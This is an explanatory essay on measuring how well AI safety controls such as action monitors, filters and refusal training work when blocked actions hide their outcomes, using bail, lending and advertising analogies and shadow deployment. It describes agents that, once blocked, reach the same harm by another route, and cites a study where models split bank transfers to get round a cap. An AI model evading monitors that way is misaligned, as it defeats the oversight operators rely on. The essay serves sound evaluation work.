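# Evaluating safety controls that prevent the outcomes needed to judge them

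## What a safety control hides when it works

A safety control is anything that stops, refuses or ends an AI system's output or action to prevent harm. Some filters screen requests before a model sees them, and others screen the model's replies. Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands or sending messages, and monitors review its actions before it takes them. Evaluating a control means estimating how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it stops. Both estimates depend on what would have happened without the control. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether anyone needed the folder.

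### One month of a monitor's log

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 proposed agent actions in a month. It blocks 500 and lets 99,500 run, of which 10 prove harmful. If an evaluator makes a table of harmful and harmless actions, with one row for blocked actions and one for allowed actions, they can fill in only the allowed row, because the blocked actions never ran.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
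|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | ? | ? | 500 |
| Executed | 10 | 99,490 | 99,500 |

The log doesn't record how many of the 500 blocked actions would have done harm. Let h be that number, which could be anything from 0 to 500. Precision, the share of blocked actions that were harmful, is h/500, so it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Recall, the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocked, is h/(h + 10), so it could be anywhere from 0% (0 of 10) to 98% (500 of 510).

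The example also assumes that 100 of the 500 blocked actions would have done harm. The evaluator does not have this number, but anyone who did could calculate the monitor's performance by division.

| Measure | Range that fits the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: harmful share of blocked actions | 0% to 100% | 20% (100 of 500) |
| Recall: blocked share of harmful actions | 0% to 98% | 91% (100 of 110) |
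| False-negative rate: executed share of harmful actions | 2% to 100% | 9% (10 of 110) |
| False-positive rate: blocked share of harmless actions | 0% to 0.5% | 0.4% (400 of 99,890) |

The log limits the false-positive rate to a narrow range, but only because blocks are rare. Even if every block were a mistake, the rate would be only 0.5%, so a low rate doesn't show that the monitor blocks the right actions. The harm rate among executed actions is also easy to misuse, because the evaluator can compute it exactly. Of 99,500 executed actions, 10 did harm, or 0.01%. The false-negative rate divides the same 10 by all harmful actions and is about 900 times as large.

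Whether the monitor is worth having also depends on the empty row. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of error in one figure, counting each missed harm as 1 and each wrongful block as ℓ. The monitor's total for the month is then 10 + 400ℓ, against 110 if every action had run. The monitor does better as long as a wrongful block counts for less than a quarter of a missed harm. An evaluator who does not know h can say only that the break-even value of ℓ is h/(500 − h), which is zero if no blocked action was harmful and grows without limit as h approaches 500.

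The two errors also tend to harm different people. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, a bad loan hurts the lender, who sees it, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and never appears in repayment records. Similarly, a company that runs agents hears about the 10 harmful actions, while its users bear the 400 wrongful blocks. Some users will complain, but a complaint does not establish that the blocked action was harmless.

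### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians describe the empty row with potential outcomes, the results that a single case would have under each possible decision. For a proposed action, Y(allow) is 1 if the action would do harm when run and 0 if it would not. Y(block) is defined the same way for the action when stopped, and D is the monitor's decision. The evaluator observes only Y(allow) if D is "allow" and only Y(block) if D is "block". The table above counts an action as harmful when Y(allow) = 1, so the evaluator lacks Y(allow) for exactly the 500 actions where D was "block". A case's counterfactual outcome is the result it would have had if the control had decided otherwise.

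In D'Amour's lending example, Y(block) is a known constant, because nobody can default on a loan that the lender never made. With agents it can vary, since an agent blocked from deleting a file may overwrite it instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a way to sort bail cases, taken from earlier research, that also works well for agents. In a preventable case, the defendant offends only if released. In a risky case, the defendant offends whatever the judge decides, and in a safe case, the defendant does not offend under either decision. A block prevents harm only in a preventable case, where Y(allow) = 1 and Y(block) = 0. The running example assumes that no harm occurs by another route after a block, so all 100 harmful blocked actions are preventable.

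The executed row also relies on the log recording outcomes correctly. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) shows how much recording errors can matter, using an invented prenatal programme that lowers newborn deaths by 0.3 per 1,000. If the records put 20 of 100 hospitals in the wrong group and miss 5% to 10% of the deaths, the apparent benefit shrinks to 0.09 per 1,000. The monitor's count of 10 harmful actions likewise includes only those that somebody noticed.

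### Borrowing from cases that went ahead

An evaluator might try to fill the blocked row by finding executed actions that resemble the blocked ones and using their harm rate. This works under two conditions. Positivity, also called support or overlap, requires that every kind of case had some chance of going ahead: P(D = allow | X = x) > 0 for every x, where X is what the log records about a case and the bar means "among cases with". Ignorability requires that, among cases with the same record, the blocked actions would have done harm as often as the executed ones did.

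A fixed threshold breaks positivity. If the monitor gives each action a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything at 0.8 or above, no action with a score of 0.9 ever runs. The logs therefore contain no executed actions comparable to the blocked ones, and collecting logs for longer doesn't help. Ignorability still holds because, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the score completely determines the decision, so the decision adds no information once the score is known.

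Software may not warn evaluators about the gap. In Labrecque's example, only the large referral hospitals adopt the programme, but a regression over all hospitals still returns a single effect, which applies only to the referral hospitals. Similarly, a model fitted to executed actions will return a probability of harm for an action that scored 0.95 by extrapolating from actions that all scored below 0.8.

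The missing outcomes also prevent evaluators from testing a looser rule, though they can still test a stricter one. D'Amour met this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had repaid. There was no repayment record where it was more lenient, because the officers had refused the loan. For the monitor, an evaluator can check a stricter threshold of 0.7 against the effects of the actions that scored between 0.7 and 0.8. A looser threshold of 0.9 would release actions whose effects nobody has seen. The problem can carry over into later versions of a rule. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that learning from the data of a deterministic rule can leave every later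 rule worse than it need be. If developers retrain the monitor on its own log, the retraining won't correct wrongful blocks above 0.8, because the log doesn't show them as mistakes.

Ignorability fails when a decision relies on information that the log doesn't record. Suppose a human reviewer, rather than the threshold, decides on 40 delete commands that look identical in the log. The reviewer knows that 30 of them target scratch copies and lets those run, but blocks the other 10 because they target live customer data. Positivity holds, because three quarters of these commands ran. None of the 30 did any harm, so an evaluator who applies their harm rate to the blocked commands concludes that all 10 blocks were mistakes, when all 10 were right. D'Amour calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles". Adding the target to the log would restore ignorability but break positivity, because the reviewer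 blocked every command aimed at live data. Richer records therefore don't always help evaluators judge the blocks, but they can reveal that no comparable commands ran.

### The same problem in bail decisions

Courts faced this problem long before AI monitors existed. A judge may detain a defendant who seems likely to miss a court date, but then never learns whether the defendant would have missed it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its usual name. Selective labels are data in which the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Those cases are not a random sample, because the decision depended on the expected outcome.

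Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either released people on a signature, with no deposit, or required cash bail. Judges required cash in 481 hearings, so for about a quarter of the cases nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature alone. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment. They could calculate how much the rate of unnecessary cash bail differed with and without the assessment, but not the rate itself in either case.

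The monitor's log lacks outcomes for only 0.5% of actions, far less than a quarter, but recall could still be anywhere between 0% and 98%. Harmful actions are rare. The evaluator knows of only 10, and the blocked row could contain as many as 500 more. The uncertainty in recall therefore depends more on the number of missing outcomes relative to known harms than on the percentage of actions with missing outcomes.

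Researchers have found selective labels in many other fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation, which is perhaps the most similar to an AI filter. The problem remains open even in bail decisions, its original setting. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compared five ways of treating the denied cases in Pennsylvania court records, and warn that systems built on such data risk reinforcing the decisions already in it.

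### How much each kind of control hides

A court cannot observe how the same defendant would have behaved under a different decision. AI systems often leave more evidence of what would have happened without the control, and how much depends on where in the system the control acts. The table orders controls roughly from those that hide the least to those that hide the most.

| Control | What remains | What is missing |
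|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The request and the full reply | What the recipient would have done with the reply |
| Action monitor | The proposed action and the steps before it | The consequences of the action |
| Input filter | The request | The reply and everything after it |
| Refusal training | The request and a refusal | The suppressed reply, which the model never wrote |
| Control that ends a run | The steps up to the stop | Every later step and its consequences |

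When an output filter blocks text, an expert can judge whether the instructions in it would work, but the text does not show whether anyone would have followed them. A proposed action is just as easy to read, but its effect depends on the state of the system at that moment. For example, a command that clears temporary files one day may delete the only copy of a file the next.

When an input filter blocks a request, the evaluator doesn't know whether the user meant harm or how the model would have replied. A question about picking locks may come from a locksmith. Even a harmful request might not have produced a harmful reply, because the model might have declined it or answered it wrongly. The evaluator can send the stored request to the model in isolation and read the reply, but a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next.

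Refusal training leaves evaluators without the output the model would otherwise have produced, and it has no separate score or threshold to log. Evaluators can send the same request to a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, but that is not the model in service. Users who learn that a model refuses certain requests may also stop making them, so evaluators no longer see those requests either.

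Ending a run can hide the most, because an agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. If a control stops a 40-step task at step 12, and the agent had only two choices at each of the 28 remaining steps, the run could have continued in about 268 million ways. The agent might have noticed its error at step 13 and repaired it, or done damage at step 30 that nothing at step 12 suggested. Blocking a single action has a milder form of the same effect, since the agent continues from a different situation than it would otherwise have faced.

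### Block counts and quiet months

Operators often know how many actions a control blocked and how many incidents occurred, but neither figure shows that the control works. In the running example, agents proposed 110 harmful actions in a month, and a fairly good monitor caught 100 of them. In a different month, agents might propose only 10 harmful actions while a worthless monitor blocks 500 actions at random. That monitor has about a 95% chance of missing all 10, in which case the second month also ends with 500 blocks and 10 incidents, the same as the first.

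A warning system can raise many alerts and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and missed 67% of those who had sepsis. The evaluators could count the misses because doctors can diagnose sepsis whether or not an alert sounds. If each alert had erased the evidence of sepsis in that patient, the evaluators would still have known that the model flagged 18% of patients, but not how many of those patients had sepsis.

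An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that next month the monitor again blocks 500 actions and no executed action does harm. Its recall is 100% if at least one blocked action would have done harm, and undefined if none would have, because there was nothing to catch. One manager may take the month without incidents as proof that the monitor works, and another as proof that the company can switch it off. The log is consistent with both views, and it would look the same if some executed actions had done harm that nobody had noticed yet.

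## Deciding what the control is compared with

Even if the two managers knew what every blocked action would have done, they might still disagree about whether the company needs the monitor, because one imagines the company with no safeguards at all and the other imagines it without the monitor but with its backups and access limits. An evaluator can judge whether the control was needed only after specifying the outcome that counts, the alternative to blocking, the unit of comparison and the time horizon.

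### Four choices

An evaluator can count broken rules, actual damage, lost work or a mix of these. Counting only broken rules favours controls that stop everything. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tests a way of forecasting unauthorised actions from a model's internal states and steering the model away from them. When the researchers steered the model Gemma-4 indiscriminately, violations fell, but its score for progress on authorised work also fell, from 0.89 to 0.585. They found this loss only because they ran a matched comparison.

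A control that blocks actions can be compared with doing nothing, a warning, a human reviewer or another control. The comparison also depends on the agent, since a control can prevent only what the agent attempts. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) measures a rule-based gate on four agents. Violations that the gate could catch appeared in about 3% of episodes for two of the agents and 24% for the other two. The gate eliminated these violations for every agent, so its measured effect was up to eight times as large for some agents as for others.

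The unit of comparison can be a single action, a trajectory (the whole sequence of an agent's steps on a task) or an entire deployment. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a blocked agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state, so a trajectory can contain three blocks and still end safely. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, judge whole trajectories, which average 14.7 turns, and find that some agents fail only after several safe steps. An evaluator who scored each action separately would record mostly safe actions in a run that ended badly. Evaluating a whole deployment also captures changes between runs, such as users giving up on the agent or models adapting to the control.

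A short time horizon can make a control look better than it is. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) describes a prototype collision alarm for aircraft landing on parallel runways. The alarm's designers treated an alert as successful if no collision followed within a fixed time, so a collision just after the limit would not have counted against it. Later steps also matter with AI agents. In *The Agent Knew*, steering cut Gemma-4's violations at the decision under test from 41% to 5.5%. Eventual violations were more common, and steering at every action cut them from 68% to 15%.

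### One monitor, three answers

The monitor in the running example averts 100 harms if it is compared with no control at all and blocked agents never cause the same harm another way, as assumed so far. Now suppose the agents work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what their commands can reach, and the sandbox would have stopped 70 of those harms. Compared with the sandbox alone, the monitor averts only 30. If 20 of the remaining 30 agents cause the same harm another way after being blocked, the monitor averts 10.

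The monitor also makes 400 needless blocks. If each one delays somebody by five minutes, the company loses about 33 hours in the month, whichever comparison the evaluator chooses.

| Comparison | Harms averted | Share of blocks that avert harm | Time lost per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other control | 100 | 20% | 20 minutes |
| A sandbox would have stopped 70 | 30 | 6% | 67 minutes |
| The same sandbox, and 20 agents find another route | 10 | 2% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

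The break-even point also falls. In the first row, the control breaks even if a wrongful block is a quarter as bad as a missed harm, and in the last row if it is a fortieth as bad.

The figure could even be negative. The monitor also blocks the 70 agents that the sandbox would have stopped, and some of them may respond by trying a route that the sandbox doesn't cover. If more than 10 of them did harm that way, the company would suffer more harm with the monitor than without it.

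### Attempts, effects and harm

Evaluators often conflate four questions: whether the model attempted something forbidden, whether the attempt would have succeeded, whether success would have caused harm, and whether blocking the attempt improved the final result.

The answers can differ for a single action. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer table without permission. The attempt is forbidden, but it would fail if the agent's account has no delete rights. If the table is an outdated duplicate, deleting it would do no harm. If the blocked agent then empties the table row by row, the block has not improved the result. The monitor's log shows the attempt, but the other three answers require evidence about what would have happened next.

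Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure attempts and effects separately. They gave two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, requests to move money in a simulated bank. The bank's policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to avoid the cap. They ran each prompt in three settings. In one, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the "Soft World", the software recorded violations but let them go through, and in the "Hard World" it blocked them.

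The main result is for Llama 3.1 on prompts that required arithmetic before the transfer. The model attempted violations in 82% of Hard World cases, while violations took effect in 41% of Soft World cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. The 41% comes from the setting where the software blocked nothing, so blocking cannot explain why it is lower than 82%. The agent also seems to have acted differently in the two settings. In the paper's example, a request to move $2,000 led to two transfers of $1,000 in the Soft World and one attempted transfer of $2,000 in the Hard World. The researchers had removed randomness from the models' choices and say the agent saw the same information in both settings, so its first transfer should have been the same.

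The gap may also come from how the researchers counted. The paper gives 50 runs for each group of prompts in each setting, but 100 for this comparison. A rate of 41% cannot come from 50 runs, because it would require 20.5 violations. It could come from 100 runs if the researchers pooled 50 from each setting. Suppose the model broke the rule in 41 of 50 runs in each setting. The pooled figures would show 82 attempts in 100 runs but only 41 that took effect, because violations could take effect only in the Soft World. The gap would then not be evidence about the model's behavior, which was the same in both settings. The published numbers fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

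Sampling error is a smaller worry, because with 50 runs the margin on a rate of 82% is about 11 percentage points either way, too small to explain a 41-point gap. However, both models are several generations old, so their violation rates are a poor guide to current agents. Llama 3.1 gave no forbidden advice in text but attempted forbidden transfers once it had the tools, and this simpler finding is more reliable than the rates.

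Researchers can test whether blocking improves the final result by running the same tasks with the control off and on. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) does this for a guardrail called AttriGuard. It runs 14 tasks in three contexts, five times each with the guardrail off and five times with it on, for 420 runs in all. The researchers recorded whether the unauthorised effect occurred and whether the effect the user had authorised still occurred. Fourteen tasks are too few to represent everything an agent does, but the design measures results rather than attempts.

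### How the baseline changes the verdict

A common definition in philosophy and law holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. The evaluator picks a default action ā to compare with the action taken, a. If x is the context, y the actual outcome and Y* the outcome that the default would have produced, then

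harm = E[max{0, U(ā, x, Y*) − U(a, x, y)}],

where U measures how well off the person is and E is an average over what might have happened under the default. Benefit is the same expression with the two U terms swapped. Because each expression ignores differences of the opposite sign, gains to some people don't cancel losses to others. On average, benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the two actions.

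For the monitor, a is "block" and ā is "allow". Blocking brings a benefit in 100 cases and a harm in 400, because lost work also makes people worse off.

Keeping the two sums separate can matter even when the totals are equal. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Similarly, two monitors could leave a company with the same number of incidents even though one of them caused some of those incidents.

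The formula does not specify which default to use, and the choice can reverse the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor fails to give a standard treatment and the patient dies. The doctor's default is to give the treatment, so the doctor's inaction did harm. A bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing has done no harm, because doing nothing is the bystander's default. Similarly, a monitor can look useful compared with having no monitor but harmful compared with the product it replaced.

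The sandbox raises a problem that philosophers call pre-emption. *Counterfactual harm* analyses a version in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by a simple comparison Alice did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues therefore separate total harm from direct harm. Total harm, which accounts for how Eve would react to what Alice does, is zero. Direct harm is calculated with Eve's behaviour held fixed as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have the clubs.

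The monitor corresponds to Alice and the sandbox to Eve, except that they prevent harm instead of causing it. For the 70 actions that both would stop, the monitor's total benefit is zero and its direct benefit is 70. An operator deciding whether to switch the monitor off needs the total, because the sandbox would still be there. An operator who wants to know how many of those actions the monitor would stop if the sandbox failed needs the direct figure. An operator who confuses the two could remove both controls, because each seems unnecessary for those 70 actions when tested with the other in place. All 70 would then get through.

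*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of wellbeing as the baseline instead of a default action, and asks whether an action caused someone to fall below it. Richens and colleagues object that this counts some blameless actions as harmful and becomes impractical when there are many possible actions. The evaluator would also still have to choose the default level.

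### False alarms and unnecessary alarms

Aviation engineers distinguish an alarm that malfunctions from one that works but wasn't needed. In US guidance on cockpit alerts, the FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), a false alert is caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, although the system that produced it is working as designed. In *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, Winder and Kuchar (2004) call an alert unnecessary if no incident would have occurred without it. Usage varies, and their 2000 report calls the same thing a "false alarm".

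Winder and Kuchar call an alert unsuccessful if an incident follows it. An alert can therefore be both successful and unnecessary, if no incident would have happened without it. With the sandbox in place, 470 of the monitor's 500 blocks are unnecessary, because 400 stop harmless actions and the sandbox would have caught the other 70. Of the 30 necessary blocks, 20 are unsuccessful even though the monitor correctly flagged the actions, because the agents find another route to the same outcome.

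These categories need different fixes. If the monitor misclassifies a harmless command as a deletion, its developers should fix the detection. If it correctly identifies a dangerous command that the sandbox would have stopped, better detection won't help, and the company has to decide whether a second layer is worth having. Blocks that people only believe to be unnecessary also matter. Winder and Kuchar warn that operators who see many such alerts may stop trusting the system and respond less to the alerts they need.

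### Writing the comparison down

An evaluator should state the comparison before gathering any data, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the baseline that makes the control look best. Most of the comparison can be stated in one sentence: "Over [time horizon], how many [outcomes] occur per [unit] with [control], compared with [alternative]?" The table gives the details for the monitor.

| To decide | Example entry |
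|---|---|
| Outcome | Lost or leaked data, and minutes of work lost to needless blocks |
| Alternative | The same agents and sandbox, with the monitor switched off |
| Unit | One agent's whole trajectory on a task |
| Time horizon | Until seven days after the task ends |
| Harm by another route | Counts against the monitor |
| Decision rule | Keep the monitor if it costs less than two hours of work per harm averted |

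Under this rule, the company keeps the monitor if no blocked agent finds another route, because the figure is then 67 minutes per harm averted. If 20 of them find one, the figure rises to 3 hours 20 minutes and the company drops the monitor.

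## Recording what the control would do: decision logs and shadow deployment

A decision log records each proposed action, the control's score and decision, and what other rules would have decided. The company can find out whether blocked agents caused the same harm another way only if the log also connects each block to what the agent did next. Evaluators can learn more through shadow deployment, which means running a control on live traffic and recording its decisions without carrying them out.

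### What to store at the moment of decision

An evaluator can look up some facts months later, such as the wording of the company's policy, but others are soon lost. The agent's next command changes its files, the supplier may retire the model version that ran that day, and an AI monitor can score the same action slightly differently each time it runs. This sample record holds what an evaluator would need for one of the 500 blocked actions.

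| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Task 3,107, step 12, first attempt |
| Proposed action | The full command, which deletes the folder "q1-exports" and everything in it |
| Context | The user's request, the 11 earlier steps and the agent's permissions |
| Versions | Agent model 4.1, monitor 2.3, monitor instructions of 2 May |
| Score and threshold | 0.86, with blocking at 0.80 or above |
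| Rule's decision and actual decision | Block, block |
| Propensity | 1.00 |
| Other rules | Threshold of 0.90: allow. Candidate monitor: allow. Sandbox: allow |
| Saved state | A copy of the files, permissions and agent's memory just before step 12 |
| Outcome | Not observed |

The record needs the full command because a label such as "file deletion" would not show which folder was at risk. The sandbox entry lets the evaluator identify the 70 harmful actions that the sandbox would have stopped anyway. An evaluator can work out later what another rule would have decided only if the rule's developers have kept the old version and the rule used nothing beyond the stored inputs. A rule that checks a live list of permissions therefore needs to run at the time of the action.

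Propensity is the probability that a case received the decision it did. It is 1 here because a fixed threshold involves no randomness, but evaluators will need it once the company releases some cases at random. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payment company Stripe logs such releases in its fraud checks. Each row contains the score, the probability of letting the payment through, the action the rule called for and the action the system took. In one example, a payment scores 65 when the limit is 50, so the rule calls for a block. The system had a one-in-five chance of letting the payment through anyway and does so, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. If Stripe logged only the final action, this payment would look like one the model had judged safe.

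The outcome arrives after the decision, so software has to attach it to a record that already exists. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service, for programs that learn from their own choices, that logs each decision when the program makes it and adds the result afterwards. Cardholders may take weeks or months to dispute a payment, so Stripe waited about 60 days before using new data. In the running example, the company should leave the outcome of an executed action open until seven days after the task ends, the time horizon it chose.

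A less obvious risk of rebuilding a record afterwards is that later information can slip into it. If an evaluator looks up an agent's "number of past violations" in June for a decision made in May, the figure may include violations from after the decision. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detection system with an automatic test for this. The test replaces every event from a chosen moment onwards with a different one and checks that no value computed for an earlier moment changes. The system also saves each decision as it happens, in a chain of entries that makes later edits detectable. It writes the entries to disk separately so that logging doesn't slow the decisions.

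### Gaps that spoil a log

If a log records decisions but not scores, the evaluator can do little more than count blocks. They cannot tell whether the 500 blocked actions scored 0.81 or 0.99, so they cannot say how many a threshold of 0.9 would release. Systems that run several checks in sequence often create the same gap by accident. If the first filter blocks an action, the more compute-intensive monitor after it never runs, and the log has no second score for the cases where the evaluator wants to compare the two. The operator can avoid this by running the second check anyway and ignoring its decision.

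Retries distort the counts. Suppose the 500 blocks came from 300 tasks, with 250 agents giving up after one block and 50 trying the same action five times, and that all 100 harmful blocked actions came from 20 of the persistent agents. Precision is 20% if the evaluator counts actions, but only 20 of the 300 tasks, or 7%, involved a harmful attempt. If each agent could have done the damage only once, the number of harms averted falls from 100 to 20. The log should therefore number the attempts and link them to the task, so that the evaluator can count by action or by task.

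This choice can determine whether a model looks as precise as hospital staff. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that warns of sudden deterioration in children in intensive care. Measured by admission, the model's precision was 12%, compared with 11% for the staff's own judgement at twice-daily meetings. Measured by alert, the model's precision was 4% and the staff's was 10%.

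Changing a threshold without recording the date can make a month of data misleading. Suppose the company lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 on the 16th. An evaluator who doesn't know this will see that some actions scoring 0.85 ran while the monitor blocked others, and may conclude that a human reviewer was overruling it. An evaluator who knows the date can use the first half of the month to see what happened when actions scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 ran. Those outcomes are a fair guide to what would happen if the monitor didn't block such actions now, as long as the agents' work did not change in the meantime. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a system that chooses between outside suppliers for each request and records its policy version with each choice. When traffic suddenly moved to another supplier, the engineers could check whether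 somebody had changed the policy beforehand.

### The danger in the log itself

Good records of blocked cases can be dangerous to keep. If an output filter stops replies that explain how to make a weapon, the log of blocked replies will contain some of the most dangerous text the model has written. A saved state can contain passwords and customer data. Anyone who steals the log gets the material the control was meant to withhold, and a developer who later trains a model on the log could teach the model that material.

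*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for decision records that allows a hash in place of a sensitive input. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. It can show that two records refer to the same text, but an expert can't read the text from it or judge whether the instructions in it would have worked. A company that wants to evaluate its blocks therefore has to keep the originals. It can put the hashes in the ordinary log and the originals in a separate store that few people can open, with a deletion date that leaves time for the evaluation.

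### Borrowing a method from online experiments

Web companies log what their software would have done because it makes their experiments more precise. In a typical experiment, a random half of users get a new feature. If the feature affects only a few people, most users add random variation and no information. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe the usual remedy of analysing only the users whom the feature could affect and then converting the result to an average for everyone. Finding those users in the half without the feature requires counterfactual logging, in which the software records what the other version would have done.

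The monitor has the same problem on a larger scale, because it blocks only 0.5% of actions. The 33 hours lost to needless blocks come to 1.2 seconds per action when spread over all actions. An evaluator who compared average task times with and without the monitor would probably not detect a loss that small among the ordinary differences between tasks.

Advertisers face a harder version of this problem, since a platform decides from moment to moment who sees an advertisement. Comparing people who saw it with people who didn't is misleading, because the platform picks people who are likely to buy. Some experimenters show the control group a charity advertisement instead and compare the two sets of viewers. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern platforms, using the example of a shoe company and a sea turtle charity. The platform learns who clicks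 on what, so it shows the shoes to people who like fashion and the turtles to people who like nature, and these two groups would have bought different numbers of shoes even without the advertisements.

Their alternative is to show the control group no special advertisement. When someone in that group opens a page, the platform runs its normal auction for the space and also a simulated one that includes the shoe company. If the shoe company wins the simulation, the platform logs a "ghost ad" and shows whatever won the real auction. The experimenter can then compare people who saw the shoe advertisement with people who would have seen it. In a test with a sports retailer, this comparison showed that the advertisements raised sales by about 11%.

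An evaluator can use the same design for a monitor by blocking on a random half of tasks and running silently on the other half. The evaluator then compares only the flagged actions in the two halves. A complication arises if something else affects whether a flagged action really stops. Advertisers meet it when a website rejects an advertisement that the platform has chosen, and Johnson and colleagues deal with it by running the simulation for both groups and dividing by the share of cases that received the advertisement. For the monitor, the formula becomes

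effect of a block = (harm rate of flagged actions in the live half − harm rate of flagged actions in the silent half) ÷ share of flagged actions in the live half that stayed blocked.

Suppose each half has 250 flagged actions. In the silent half, 50 of them do harm, a rate of 20%. In the live half, a human reviewer overturns 25 blocks, all correctly, so 90% of the actions stay blocked and none of the 250 does harm. The estimated effect of blocking is (0% − 20%) ÷ 0.9, a fall of about 22 percentage points in the harm rate. This is correct for the 225 actions that stayed blocked, since 50 of them would have done harm. Comparing those 225 with all 250 flagged actions in the silent half would give only 20 points, because the reviewer removed harmless actions from the live half alone. Johnson and colleagues warn that people often make this mistake when evaluating advertisements.

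With this method, only the first advertisement, real or ghost, is comparable between the groups. Once a real advertisement leads someone to visit the shop's website, the platform may show that person many more. The ghost log can't reproduce this, because nobody in the control group saw the advertisement that would have prompted the visit. The same limit applies to agents. The first flagged action in a task arises in the same way whether the monitor is live or silent, but after that, one agent has been blocked and the other has carried on. The evaluator should therefore match tasks on the first flag and compare everything that follows as part of the result.

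### Running the monitor with nothing else in place

Shadow deployment is simplest when no other control is active. The software sends the monitor a copy of each proposed action before the action runs. The monitor scores the action and the software logs the monitor's decision, but the action goes ahead regardless. The decision should be hidden from the agent, which might change course if it saw it, and from the people who later look for damage, who might search harder after a flagged action. When the time horizon has passed, the evaluator adds the outcomes to the log.

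For the running example, a silent month fills in the row that was empty before.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,490 | 99,500 |

The evaluator can now calculate the monitor's precision and recall, but 100 harms occurred that the monitor would have prevented. This may be acceptable if the harms are lost drafts, but not if they are leaked customer databases.

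A shorter run would allow fewer harms but give a less certain estimate of the monitor's precision. One silent day would let about three preventable harms happen and produce about 17 flagged actions. If 3 of the 17 proved harmful, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from 4% to 43%, so the company would suffer the harms and still be unable to tell a poor monitor from a good one.

Even so, a short silent run can find faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in development. When researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors the results, it scored 0.50. The new patients differed from those in the original data in age and in which kidney was affected, and the hospital had changed its image format. After the researchers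 corrected for these differences, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. A monitor can fail for equally ordinary reasons, such as a new version of the agent that formats its commands differently.

### A candidate behind the present monitor

Companies rarely switch off a working control to test it. More often, they leave the current monitor on and run a candidate alongside it without letting it block anything. Suppose the candidate flags 400 of the 500 actions that the current monitor blocks. It also flags 100 of the actions that run, and 4 of those turn out to be harmful.

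| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | ? | ? | 400 |
| Only the present monitor flags | ? | ? | 100 |
| Only the candidate flags | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Neither flags | 6 | 99,394 | 99,400 |

The log now contains enough information to decide whether to add the candidate monitor. If the company adds it and blocks whatever either monitor flags, it stops 4 of the 10 harmful actions that now get through, but makes 96 more needless blocks. At five minutes each, those blocks take up eight hours, or two hours per harmful action stopped. The company's rule was to add the monitor only if that figure was less than two hours, so the candidate narrowly fails.

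Replacing the present monitor is a different matter, because the company would then release the 100 actions that only the present monitor flags. Let j be the number of those that would do harm, and k the number of harmful actions among the 400 that both monitors flag. The candidate's recall is

(k + 4) / (k + j + 10),

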